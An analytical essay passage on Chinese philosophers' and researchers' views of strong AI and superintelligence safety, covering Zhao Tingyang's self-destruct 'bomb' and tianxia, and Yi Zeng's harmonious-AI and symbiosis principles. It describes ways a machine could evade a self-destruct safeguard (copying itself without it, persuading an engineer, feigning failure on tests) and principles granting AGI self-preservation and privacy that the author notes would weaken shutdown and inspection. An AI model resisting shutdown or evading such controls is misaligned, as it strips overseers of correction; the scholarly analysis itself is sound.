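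Zhang also doubts that tools can remain obedient as they become more intelligent. He thinks a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so its makers cannot also have complete control over it. If he is right, Zhou's obedient tools become harder to keep obedient as they improve, even if nobody sets out to build strong AI. I find this the most useful objection to Zhou in the exchange, although Zhang did not present it as one.

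Zhang has become blunt about the distant risks. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops subjective consciousness, and has said that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves and should restrict and regulate them. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But his worry about unreliable systems predates the current excitement over language models, and he pairs it with ordinary proposals such as rigorous testing, supervision throughout development and international cooperation.

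### Zhou's premises by 2026

Zhou's description of the mainstream did not stay accurate. In a debate translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, said: "The current goal in AI is AGI." The *Communications of the CCF* itself published Zhou Bowen's *Building AGI through Specialized Generalist AI* (2024). Zhang Bo gave the closing remarks at AGI-Next, a 2026 gathering in China covered in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Huang had probably been closer to wider opinion all along, since most respondents to the survey in Zeng and Sun (2023), *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, thought people could and should develop it. The government's language is a partial exception, as Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes official Chinese statements on AGI as more cautious than the American debate.

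The claim that nobody knew a route to strong AI has also held up poorly, at least for general ability. The language models that undermined Zhu's parrot comparison came from machine learning, Zhou's own specialty, and nobody had to copy a brain or settle what consciousness is to build them. Zhou can still say that these systems are not strong AI in his sense, because no one has shown that they have minds. But a machine can disobey its users or do their jobs without having a mind. The Chinese-language essay *AI歷史的重要里程碑* (2026) ("Important milestones in AI history") says that AGI is widely expected within a few years and that the world is on the edge of the "technological singularity", the idea that William Wang had dismissed in 2015.

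Zhou's moral claim is the one that has gained force. He addressed it to researchers who believe their work will succeed, and in 2018 he could assume there were hardly any, but now there are a great many. In China Daily's interview *Superintelligence development* (2026), Yi Zeng discussed an open letter that calls for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories define superintelligence by what it can do, so they avoid the puzzle about consciousness. They also ask for a rule that binds every developer, whereas Zhou appealed to the individual researcher. Such a rule would partly answer Huang's objection that nobody can halt the process, provided governments are willing to enforce it on one another.

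## Zhao Tingyang's 2018 essay on near worries and distant dangers

In 2018 the CASS philosopher Zhao Tingyang published 人工智能“革命”的“近忧”和“远虑” ("Near worries and distant concerns about the AI 'revolution'") in the journal 哲学动态 (*Philosophical Trends*). In it he considers how people could live safely with strong AI, which Zhou and Huang said little about when they argued that year over whether anyone should build it. Jeffrey Ding introduced a full English translation to readers abroad in *The Bostrom of China*. Like Bostrom, Zhao treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence, but his remedy relies on an ancient Chinese idea of world order.

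### Four worries that need no superintelligence

Zhao called one near worry the paradox of the self-driving car, in which a car can avoid three pedestrians only by steering into a wall and killing its passenger. This resembles the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram to kill one person instead of five, but Zhao treated the two as separate problems. There are good reasons to separate them. The bystander makes a single choice on the spot about strangers, while a carmaker has to write a rule in advance for every car it sells, a rule that may lead to its own customers' deaths. Buyers may want other people's cars to protect pedestrians and their own to protect the passenger, so a rule that most people approve of could still discourage them from buying the car.

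Ding reports that, in discussing unemployment, Zhao argued that Marx had failed to predict high technology. Marx expected workers to overthrow a system that depended on their labour. If machines do the labour, workers can no longer put pressure on their employers by striking, because production would continue without them.

At a public discussion held by the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017) (*Wenhui Bao*) in July 2017, a personnel manager described a workshop at a solar-panel factory in Hangzhou that had gone from more than 300 people to 80 after bringing in robot arms. Another speaker, the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan, distrusted the usual assurance that new jobs replace old ones. He noted that AI experts also said machines could take over more than 90% of jobs, and asked whether the new jobs fell within that 90%. Zhao later took a calmer view, reasoning that earlier technological revolutions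 had also caused mass unemployment and societies had recovered each time. But those recoveries are weak evidence about machines that could do the new jobs as well.

Zhao also worried that people would become estranged from one another. He follows Confucius in holding that people become fully human by recognising others as human, so he sees estrangement as more than loneliness. At a Berlin meeting on his political philosophy, published in Chinese as *柏林论辩* ("Berlin debates", 2019), he described villages where neighbours helped build one another's houses and took turns bringing in the harvest without pay. This help created close ties, and he thought the custom had largely faded since capitalism spread in China in the 1990s. If machines did the building and harvesting, neighbours would have no occasion to help one another in this way.

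His remaining near worry was AI weapons. A government can regulate its own cars and retrain its own workers, but if it gives up AI weapons while its rivals keep them, it becomes vulnerable. Zhao's proposals for superintelligence face the same problem.

### Danger from self-awareness

In a follow-up paper, Zhao (2019) argued that self-consciousness, rather than great ability, would make a machine dangerous. He uses "Turing machine" for a program that stays within the rules people gave it, however fast it works. A "super-Turing machine" could examine those rules and replace them. He thinks the decisive step would be for a machine to invent a language as flexible as human speech. Xuejian Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, that the machine could use this language to reinterpret and rebuild every program. It could then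 revise any instruction its makers gave it.

Zhao calls this an ontological problem, meaning that it concerns which kinds of being exist and on whose terms. He compares it with the story of creation, in which God could safely give people free will because he remained infinitely more powerful than they were. If people gave free will to a superintelligence, they would be making something stronger than themselves, and nothing would oblige it to keep a place for them.

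Zhao's account of the threshold is the weakest part of his argument. Programmers routinely write programs that read and alter other programs, and a program can do the same to a copy of its own code without being aware of anything. Zhao appeals to the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed a mathematical statement that in effect refers to its own unprovability. Zhao is wrong to think Gödel had to force this self-reference on mathematics from outside, because Gödel built the statement from ordinary arithmetic, which already had the capacity for it.

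Zhao is also too confident that people can control any machine without self-awareness. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'strong AI' will change the world", 2016) makes a similar claim, putting any loss of control over existing machines, including AlphaGo, in the same class as accidents with aircraft, dams or nuclear power. But the objection to Zhou Zhihua applies here too. A machine without a mind can still do enormous damage if its target is badly chosen. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, takes roughly this view in a 2026 book. According to CGAIG's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a notice from a Fudan research centre, he thinks the greatest threat is a machine's "autonomous logic" rather than malevolence, and that even a machine that shared human goals could bring about a "civilizational reset" by pursuing them without limit.

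### Human values as a source of hostility

Zhao thinks that value loading, or giving a machine human values, could make matters worse, though it is the obvious remedy if a superintelligence might disregard people. Zhu's group tried it on a small scale. In the 2019 paper, Zhao argued that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostilities rest on them. A machine that learned from history what people care about would learn kindness, but also conquest, revenge and the wish to rule.

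This is a serious objection to Zhu's method, since an observer who infers values from behaviour will pick up spite as readily as harmless preferences. It is weaker against giving a machine selected values, such as concern for others, though somebody then has to choose the selection and defend it. A machine could also know that people seek revenge without wanting revenge itself, and it would need that knowledge to protect anyone.

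A machine without human values could still do harm. The tidying robot threw away the manuscript without any hostility toward its owner. Zhao seems to accept this elsewhere, because he also fears that people and superintelligence will compete for resources. Two parties can fight over something simply because both need it, so not all hostility comes from human desires.

The ethicist He Huaihong of Peking University shared some of Zhao's doubts about teaching values to machines. Writing in 2018, he wanted people to restrict what intelligent machines can do before trying to shape what they value, and proposed keeping them specialised, small and as far as possible non-violent. His approach avoids the question of which values are good, but it relies on preventing superintelligence and offers little help if someone builds one anyway. In the 2026 China Daily interview, Yi Zeng took almost the opposite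 view, hoping that a superintelligence would develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. Zhao, by contrast, thought people should fear a machine that can form its own values.

### Unlimited energy

Zhao looked for safety mainly in conditions other than the machine's values. The conditions Ding lists are practically boundless energy, a self-destruct device and a new kind of world politics.

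The energy, perhaps from extremely efficient solar power, is meant to keep people and superintelligence from competing for resources. It would remove one cause of conflict for a time. Sunlight reaches the earth at roughly 170,000 terawatts and people use about 20, so demand could grow about 8,500-fold before exceeding the supply. That would take some 300 years at 3% growth a year, or about 13 years if a superintelligence doubled total demand every year.

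People and machines may also both want land, metals or fresh water. Some things cannot be made abundant, such as the final say over whether the machine stays switched on. While explaining his doubts about democracy, Zhao told the Berlin meeting that good things are far fewer than people's desires. That remark also counts against his energy condition.

### A program that destroys itself

Zhao's technical proposal was to build a kind of bomb into the AI system that would go off if the system tried to modify its own programming. A simple version might calculate a short number from the protected code, called a fingerprint, and continually check that the code still matched it. If the system changed a line, the check would fail and the bomb would erase the system.

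A learning system, however, changes all the time. Its designers would have to protect a core and leave the rest free to develop, but changes in the rest can alter what the core does. Suppose the core contains the rule "obey your owner". The machine could leave those words untouched and still learn a new idea of who its owner is. A better checker would judge behaviour as well as code, but by Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, no general procedure can do this correctly for every program.

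A clever machine could also leave the protected code alone and write a second program without the bomb. It could persuade an engineer to disable the bomb, a problem that Western work on shutdown also faces. Jiang suggested at the Shanghai round table that an ill-intentioned AI might avoid alarming anyone by deliberately failing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A machine capable of that could presumably wait until it found a way round the bomb.

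A software fault or a hacker could set off the device in a system that runs a hospital. Operators would have reason to disconnect it, and companies that left it out could sell a more dependable product. The device would also give a machine that valued its survival a reason to see people as a threat, even if both had plenty of energy.

In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) says that the proposer of a "Gödel bomb", which he describes as a thought experiment, has abandoned the idea. The idea is almost certainly Zhao's, given the name and his interest in Gödel. Yang would prefer a superintelligence that treats human beings as ends and shuts itself down when people order it to, without arguing or copying itself. But a machine that reliably did so would already have the right values, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Zhao does not claim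 to know either. In a recommendation for Yang's 2026 book, which CGAIG printed, he wrote that all response strategies have shortcomings and "may prove ineffective".

### Tianxia and rivalry between states

A self-destruct device protects people only if every developer installs one, so Zhao's technical condition depends on his political one. The discussion at the Shanghai round table shows how hard the political condition is to meet. Jiang compared AI research to raising a tiger because it is still too small to eat anyone, and said that people should stop some technologies at the source. The neuroscientist Lin Longnian replied that American and British scientists would carry on, and that if China stopped, it would be as backward and defenceless as it had been a century earlier. Jiang largely gave way, classing AI among the controversial technologies that China now had no choice but to develop.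 He said China should approach military AI as it had once approached its nuclear and satellite programmes.

Zhao blames this kind of trap on modern individualism, in which choices that are reasonable for each party add up to an unreasonable result for all. His alternative is *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", a world order that includes everyone and so has no outsiders to treat as enemies. He takes the concept from the Zhou dynasty, about 3,000 years ago. According to Xuejian Zhou, Zhao believes only a tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks. Its global authority could, for example, limit any high-risk behaviour.

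Its two most relevant principles here are "relational rationality", which puts reducing mutual hostility ahead of one's own exclusive gain, and "Confucian improvement", under which one person's position improves if and only if everyone else's does too. The second is stricter than the economists' Pareto improvement, which requires only that somebody gains and nobody loses.

A simple game shows what these principles can and cannot do. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI research or to race. The invented numbers show how well each state does, with state A first.

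| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states are racing, moving to joint restraint is a Confucian improvement because each gains 2. But once both restrain, either can gain another 1 by breaking the agreement. Zhao's principle favors joint restraint but gives a self-interested state no reason to maintain it. If racing alone brought only 2 instead of 4, joint restraint would hold as long as each state trusted the other. Lasting restraint therefore depends largely on whether governments think they could win a race, and tianxia does not change that belief.

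Luise Müller, a legal scholar at Dresden, raised the same problem at the Berlin meeting. She asked what would produce cooperation and keep it stable, and whether this would require a central power to punish those who refused. Zhao answered that altruists are too few to support a stable order and that he trusts neither political authority nor present-day democracy. He admitted that he had no practical strategy.

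Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at Kassel, asked why Zhao needed relational rationality, since self-interested people can learn to keep agreements so that others will keep dealing with them. Zhao replied that his principle rules out war and winner-takes-all results, and that trust creates gains that nobody could get alone. This explains why states would benefit from thinking as he recommends, but Pfannkuche's argument at least starts from motives they already have. Superintelligence might undermine both arguments, because a state that expects to win outright may not expect to need partners again.

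Other critics worried about who would hold power. Sun Xiangchen of Fudan University said that tianxia had never been more than an ideal and that the reality was probably more despotic. Ralph Weber of Basel thought Zhao's book implied that China should become the core of the new order. Zhao told Sun that the theory was his own reinvention and did not depend on what the Zhou dynasty had achieved. In his reply to Weber, he discussed historical sources and the relation between facts and ideals but did not address the suspicion about China. He conceded to the meeting's chairman, Hans Feger, that the lack of a concept of individual autonomy had brought China many disasters, and said Chinese philosophy should adopt one.

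Zhao's safeguard against bad collective decisions is a form of voting he calls "smart democracy". The people first choose what they want, then two committees of respected scholars, one for science and one for the humanities, approve or veto the choice. Such committees could block a popular but dangerous AI project, but only if they recognised the danger. In 2018, a science committee that included Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun would have split over strong AI.

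Tianxia, then, mostly assumes that states have already overcome the rivalry that makes AI hard to restrain. Governments willing to create an authority over every laboratory in the world would trust one another enough to sign a much narrower treaty on AI. Confucian improvement could still help in negotiating such a treaty, since it implies that the leading country must get something in return for slowing down.

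### Other philosophers, and the view from 2026

Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* argues that Chinese traditions of thought help explain why China has panicked less than the West about existential risks from AI. Zhao, Jiang and He Huaihong are clear exceptions. The Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa is a better example of the calmer attitude. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of AI", 2019), he acknowledged that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even exterminate people. But he was hopeful because he thought people raise their own intellectual powers as they improve their machines, and will from now on consciously promote their own evolution.

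Jiang had considered a similar future and disliked it. He told the audience at 文汇报's discussion that if engineers can implant memories, people who merge with machines may no longer know who they are, and the merger may be only a gentle way of eliminating them. Han's optimism also depends on people improving fast enough to keep up with software, which seems unlikely without changes as drastic as those Jiang feared.

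By 2026 some Chinese philosophers of technology were treating superintelligence as a practical problem. Yang argued in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI", 2025) that superintelligence would not simply continue the development of narrow AI, partly because AI would change from a tool into an agent. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, take up Zhao's notion of an "ontological event", meaning an event that changes the basis of human life. They call the danger "spherical risk", a term based on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's work on spheres. They argue that laws grading AI products by hazard miss this danger because people increasingly live inside intelligent systems and depend on them.

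They propose an "intelligent contract" between people and machines, and a system called Ethicist AI to carry it out. The system would watch for ethical conflicts, suspend them and pass them to people for a decision. It would use four-valued logic, which usually means that a statement can be true, false, both or neither, so the system could record a conflict without having to settle it.

Yang and colleagues observe that a state which made a contract out of necessity may abandon it once it becomes strong enough. They hope that a contract for mutual benefit will last longer. But a superintelligence might be strong enough from the start to leave, and it would have reason to stay only if people could offer something it couldn't get without them.

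## Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the idea of harmonious AI

Zhao Tingyang expected a superintelligence to be a rival and looked for ways to protect people from it. In the same year, Yi Zeng, at the CAS Institute of Automation, asked how people and such machines could live together. Zeng builds software and robots that imitate parts of the brain, and writes on ethics. His group published a short set of Harmonious AI Principles in 2018, and a study that compared them with 26 other sets of AI principles from around the world.

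### Counting what 27 sets of principles mention

In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 13 sets of AI principles from universities, professional bodies and non-profits, 4 from governments and 10 from companies. They left out technical standards and older rules for robots. They took mainly the titles of the principles from each document, plus any comments needed to understand them. The Harmonious AI Principles were the only Chinese set.

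They then chose ten topics and picked keywords for each by hand. ASI, in the last row, stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Topic | Some of its keywords |
|---|---|
| Humanity | dignity, freedom, well-being, human-centered |
| Collaboration | partnership, cooperation, dialogue |
| Share | equal, equity, inequality |
| Fairness | justice, bias, discrimination |
| Transparency | explainable, predictable, audit |
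| Privacy | personal information, data protection |
| Security | cyberattack, hacks, confidential |
| Safety | verification, controllable, human control |
| Accountability | responsibility |
| AGI/ASI | AGI, superintelligence |

Because Zeng's group worked in English, it had to separate safety from security, while the Chinese word *anquan* means both. The group counted human control as part of safety.

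A search for "fairness" alone would miss a document that only says "unfair", so the group widened its lists with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program gives to a word after processing a great deal of text, in this case news articles. Words that turn up in similar contexts get similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity:

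similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If "fairness" were (4, 3) and "unfair" were (3, 4), their similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. If "tractor" were (−3, 4), its similarity to "fairness" would be 0.

For each keyword, the group ranked other words by similarity and kept only those above the first one whose meaning had obviously strayed. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". Searching with the wider lists turned up noticeably more topics, though someone still had to judge where to cut each list off.

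Coverage was the share of the ten topics that a document mentioned, and a single use of one keyword counted as a mention. The Harmonious AI Principles mentioned eight topics, which gave them 80% coverage and joint 7th place. They fell to 16th when the group ranked the documents by keywords, because they touched on many subjects in little detail. The principles of SAP, a German software company, ranked higher by keywords (10th) than by topics (joint 14th), because they covered collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety in detail but apparently missed three other topics.

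The ranking by topics is therefore very coarse, since a single word could add a topic to a document's count. SAP, with seven topics, ranked joint 14th, while the Harmonious AI Principles, with eight, ranked joint 7th.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledged a more basic weakness, which is that the same word can mean different things in different documents. In the Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, "race" refers to an arms race and belongs under collaboration. In a list by UNI Global Union, an international trade union body, it appears next to gender and sexual orientation and belongs under fairness. "Self-improvement" in the Asilomar document refers to a dangerous ability in an AI system, but in a Japanese code of ethics it refers to something expected of AI researchers.

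Keyword counts also cannot distinguish support from opposition, so a document that dismissed superintelligence as a fantasy would score the same on the topic as one with a detailed plan for it.

The group also compared the three types of publisher. Companies mentioned collaboration more often than the others did, and security and privacy less often. Governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic bodies did, but there were only four government documents. Comparing every pair of publisher types on every topic would also take 30 tests, and one or two of those would probably look significant by chance.

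Most of the 27 sets did not deal with AGI or superintelligence at all, which is the study's most important finding for alignment. Zeng and colleagues gave no exact number, and their few keywords may have missed documents that described very capable systems in other words. Still, they thought the omission serious enough to recommend long-term planning for the risks. This was unusual for a study funded by a research centre of China's science ministry, since the State Council's plan of the previous year contained little about the distant future.

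Zeng's group kept adding to the collection. Zeng reports in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* that it held at least 76 sets of principles by the end of October 2020, and that none covered more than 70% of a finer list of topics. In 2018, one set had covered all ten topics on the earlier list. The drop probably reflects the finer list, since a longer list is harder to cover fully. Zeng concluded from the numbers that sets of principles should complete one another rather than compete.

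### The case against human-centred principles

The 2018 study also recommended a move "from human-centered to harmonious" principles, which would treat both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The keyword counts do not support this recommendation. "Human-centered" was a keyword under humanity, alongside "dignity" and "freedom", so the counts could not show whether a document treated human interests as the only concern or as one of several.

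Some of the 27 documents had already considered non-humans. The Montreal Declaration aimed to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. The Japanese code required an AI to follow the same ethical rules as researchers before it could become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The engineers' association IEEE, by contrast, wanted AI to remain subordinate to human judgement and control for the foreseeable future.

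Unlike most of the others, the Harmonious AI Principles give people duties towards machines. A list from Zeng's research centre, *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, names him as their author. In a study of East Asia summarised in Heath (2020), *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, the researcher Danit Gal found that the principles call for harmony through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. Under the principles, for example, AI should have privacy and people should not be biased against it. Gal placed countries on a scale from treating AI as a tool to treating it as a partner. She put China's government and companies near the tool end, but found a strong interest in partnership among Chinese academics.

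Zeng gave his reasons in a 2019 interview with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (Junhua Zhu, 2022) quotes the interview at length. Zeng called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted" because they may describe people's relation to nature badly and would no longer fit if AI became self-conscious or a moral agent. He also thought that people would have to change to live in a society with AI, so listing standards for the machines was not enough.

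The point about nature is sound. A human-centred rule can protect a forest because people need timber and clean air, but it gives no reason to protect a species that nobody will ever use or notice. But it does not follow that machines deserve the same concern, because animals can suffer and nobody has shown that computers can.

Zeng's argument about AI depends on moral agency and moral patienthood, which philosophers usually separate. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it, while a moral patient is something that others can wrong. A baby is a patient but not yet an agent. If an AI became an agent, people could reasonably blame it for breaking a promise, but they would owe it privacy only if it were also a patient. Self-consciousness might make a machine both, which may be why Zeng doesn't separate them, but an intelligent machine without experiences might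 be neither.

When Zeng says that people must change, he means more than the usual adaptation to new technology, such as learning to look both ways before crossing a road. In the later slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng says that alignment with human values is not enough and that the values themselves must be able to change. That is much harder to accept, because people would be giving up part of the standard by which they judge whether the machines are behaving well.

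### The sources of harmony

Zeng cites the phrase 和衷共济 (*he zhong gong ji*) as the Chinese root of his idea. It means roughly working together with one heart to get through difficulty. He attributes it to the *Book of Documents*, an ancient collection of speeches by rulers and ministers, and compares it to sharing Noah's ark. Only the first half of the phrase, about being of one heart, comes from that book, where it concerns respectful cooperation in government. The second half, about crossing water together, comes from another classic, the *Discourses of the States*.

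He also traces harmony to Confucius, around 500 BCE, and extends it from the self, the family and the government to different races and countries, and finally to people and AI. The last step is much larger than the others, because family members and foreigners all know hunger and grief from their own lives, while an AI may know neither.

His other two sources come from Japan and Africa. *Wa* (和), written with the same character as Chinese *he*, is peaceful unity in a group whose members put the community before their own interests. Ubuntu is an African philosophy with the motto "I am because we are". A person with ubuntu supports others and does not feel threatened when others are "able and good".

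These sources help Zeng show that harmony is not only a Chinese value, but they are not entirely consistent. He describes *wa* as involving conformity, yet he sums up his own ideal as "Be in harmony, yet be different!", which echoes a saying of Confucius that a noble person seeks harmony and not sameness. Dissent is therefore a problem under *wa* but may be central to Zeng's ideal. Ubuntu is difficult to apply to a superintelligence, because it makes sense to feel unthreatened by someone who is both able and good, and people could be sure only that a superintelligence was able.

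### Why a machine has to understand

Zeng thinks current AI cannot be moral because it processes information without understanding it. In 2020 Zeng illustrated this with the software that assigns orders to food-delivery riders in China. When some riders delivered faster, the system required the same speed from everyone and fined those who fell behind. Riders risked their lives by breaking traffic rules to keep up. Zeng said such systems "do not know what it means to kill people."

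The argument has roughly three steps. An agent has to understand what its actions mean for others in order to treat them morally. That requires some idea of them as beings with their own beliefs and feelings. The agent can only have that idea if it has a sense of itself, so that it can tell its own situation from theirs. Zeng concludes that researchers should build a sense of self before they build morality.

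His slides support this by citing the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529). Wang held that knowledge and action are one, so someone who really knows what is good will also do it. If this is true of machines, understanding would lead to good conduct. But most people know of cases where someone understood perfectly well that an act was cruel and did it anyway.

The delivery example also suggests that the problem lay with the managers rather than the machine, since they chose the targets and the fines and knew what a road accident was. A simple limit on delivery times, based on legal speeds, would have protected the riders even if the computer understood nothing. Zeng could reply that no one can write such a limit in advance for every situation. That is a good reason to want machines that understand, but it does not show that such machines would care.

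### Three robots in front of a mirror

Zeng lays out a path from self-perception to moral AI. A robot first learns to perceive its own body and distinguish itself from others. It then develops cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another individual believes or wants, and emotional empathy, the ability to share what the other feels. Altruism, moral intuition and moral reasoning come later.

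A 2017 paper that he published with Yuxuan Zhao, Jun Bai and Bo Xu describes how Zeng's group tested an early step. The test was based on the mirror test for animals, in which researchers mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal then touches the mark on its own body, they infer that it recognises itself.

The robots' test relied on movement instead. The group gave each robot a network of artificial spiking neurons, the kind that Huang Tiejun wanted to build in hardware. A connection between two neurons grew stronger or weaker depending on which fired first. Through this rule, each robot learned what it should expect to see when it moved. The group then placed three identical-looking robots in front of a mirror and had them move randomly at the same time. Each robot picked out its own reflection.

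Movement helps a robot identify its own reflection because another robot is unlikely to keep matching it by chance. If every robot chose at random from ten movements, a particular neighbour would match it one time in ten, and three times in a row one time in a thousand. The robot therefore only has to find the reflection that keeps moving as it expects.

For the same reason, a robot's success in the mirror test is weak evidence of self-consciousness. A program could match expected with observed movement without having any experience of being itself, and even a thermostat compares an expected reading with an actual one. An animal's passing the test is stronger evidence than a robot's, because nobody designed the animal to solve that problem. The experiment also could not show anything about morality, because no robot in it could help or harm another. It did establish that a robot controlled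 by a network partly modelled on biology can learn to tell its own body from others that look the same.

The group has since worked on later steps, including a 2020 model of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to others, and a 2022 model of robot pain. Zeng describes the altruistic behaviour achieved so far as "very initial", so there is least evidence for the step his argument most depends on. A swindler uses excellent cognitive empathy to find victims, and a machine that could understand what people think but did not care about them might likewise be more dangerous than one that could do neither.

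In an interview with CAS, Zeng contrasted this kind of research with generative AI, which relies heavily on human data and may pick up mistakes that nobody has noticed. He may be right about the mistakes, but generative systems have advanced much faster than brain-inspired robots, so people may have to live with very capable machines long before anyone builds the kind he considers safe.

### Vagueness and politics

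Almost everyone favours harmony, so it is a weak guide when people disagree. Suppose a family wants to erase a household robot's memory before selling it, and the robot asks to keep it. Respect and empathy could support either side, and "harmony" only describes the good outcome after someone has settled the matter. Zeng's phrase "optimizing symbiosis" (优化共生), which appears in the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, has a similar problem. It describes people and AI adapting to each other for mutual benefit. Optimising normally means getting as much as possible of something, but Zeng has not said how to measure the benefit, or how much human loss a gain to AI could justify.

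Other ethical principles share this weakness. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, found a large gap between China's broad ethical principles and the laws and standards that would put them into practice. "Fairness" and "human dignity" are also vague, but courts have made them more precise over many years. Harmony could develop in the same way, though it has had little comparable testing so far.

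The political objection is that a government could use the language of harmony to present criticism of its AI systems as a threat. Under Hu Jintao, China's leader from 2002 to 2012, the "harmonious society" was an official slogan, and internet users joked that censors had "harmonised" the posts they deleted. Zeng's slides also call for "a human community for shared future", which closely resembles Xi Jinping's main foreign-policy slogan.

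The best reply rests on the distinction between harmony and sameness. If harmony needs differences, silencing people destroys it. Zeng's own conduct partly supports this reading. In 2020 he publicly criticised systems that use cameras to track schoolchildren's faces and emotions in class, and he listed China first among the places where they had appeared. He thought the systems damaged the relationship between teachers and pupils, and he imagined a child who grew up under such cameras wanting to invent something to defeat AI surveillance. However, this is only one scholar's use of the idea, and officials can still use it differently.

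### How UNESCO reworded "harmony"

The political associations mattered when Zeng took his idea to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. As a member of the expert group that worked on its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, he proposed harmonious symbiosis as one of the core values. Junhua Zhu describes the negotiation, relying on an earlier account by Tian.

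Several experts and government representatives from Asia and Africa approved the proposal. Others could not accept the words "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体), the full form of Xi's slogan. The negotiators settled on "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and all 193 member states adopted the text in November 2021.

The objection to the second phrase is easy to understand, since a government that accepted it would have seemed to endorse Chinese foreign policy. "Harmony" had support beyond China, and Zeng could point to similar ideas elsewhere, so it might have had a better chance if the proposal had not paired it with a slogan.

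According to Junhua Zhu, experts from various countries saw the result as a real inclusion of non-Western values, because the recommendation also says that AI must not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment. This is partly fair, since Zeng had complained that human-centred principles neglect nature, and the final text gives nature a place. But AI is not among those who are to coexist, and appears only as a possible threat to them. The negotiators therefore accepted Zeng's concern for nature without accepting that people and machines might have obligations to each other.

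The word "interconnected" may have been easier to agree on because it fits ubuntu at least as well as it fits Confucian thought. Zeng now shows the UNESCO wording next to ubuntu on a slide that also names Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria who served on the same expert group.

### Symbiosis and human control

Zeng had more freedom in his own *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023). The document describes an imagined society with at least nine forms of life, including humans, animals, plants, AGI, superintelligence, people with brain implants and digital copies of people. It excludes present AI as a lifeless tool, and includes AGI and superintelligence only because it defines them as having life. A system could match people in every mental ability without being alive in any ordinary sense, and the principles give no test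 for whether a system is alive.

The principles are far more detailed than the 2018 ideas about respect and empathy, and the detail brings out a conflict with human control:

- AGI and superintelligence should protect their own existence, as long as they do not endanger humans or other intelligent beings. They may lose that protection through a legal decision if they break the law.
- People should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups for humanity's overall benefit. There is an exception for extreme risks to human existence.
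- People should respect the privacy of AI, provided it poses no actual challenge to human safety.
- AGI and superintelligence should take part in making the society's laws.

Each clause is reasonable if the machine is a trustworthy fellow citizen, but it is hard to find out whether it is. Operators who suspect that an AI has bad aims may need to inspect its internal workings, but the privacy clause seems to require them to know about the danger first. An AI with a duty to preserve itself also has a reason to resist being switched off, and a court would probably be too slow to help. The clause on lawmaking raises another problem because software is easy to copy, and the principles do not specify whether a thousand copies of one AGI would have one vote or a thousand.

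Shortly before, Zeng had contributed to quite different rules, the science ministry's ethical norms of September 2021, under which people may halt an AI system at any time. The two documents are compatible if the norms apply to tools and the later principles to living AI, but then control would weaken just when machines became powerful enough to make it important.

The paper's main answer is that a superintelligence would probably be kinder than people are. It argues that a superintelligence surpasses humans in every cognitive ability, including social intelligence, and is therefore also likely to surpass them in empathy and altruism. The inference to altruism is doubtful, because altruism depends on what one wants rather than on how well one understands feelings. The paper appears to recognise this elsewhere, since it tells designers to build empathy and altruism into AI and people to check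 the beings they create. Neither instruction would matter much if kindness came automatically with intelligence.

They also warn that new forms of intelligence are less likely to live in harmony with people if people cannot live in harmony with existing life. This is plausible for machines that learn from human behaviour. Zhao was wary of value loading because of the same fear, while Zeng concludes that people should improve their own values.

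In the later slides Zeng gives more weight to control. He wants red lines for both AI and people, and says there must be "no giving up of meaningful and sufficient human control". He worries that an AI able to evolve might change its goals, exploit human limitations or deceive people without their noticing. He still presents preventing such risks as the passive part of the work and symbiosis as the active part.

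### Co-alignment

By 2025 Zeng was dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and director of a Beijing laboratory for "safe AI and superalignment", according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference. Superalignment means aligning systems much more intelligent than people. In the 2025 paper *Redefining Superalignment*, Zeng and his colleagues replaced the usual one-way aim with "co-alignment", in which people and AI both shape their shared values over time.

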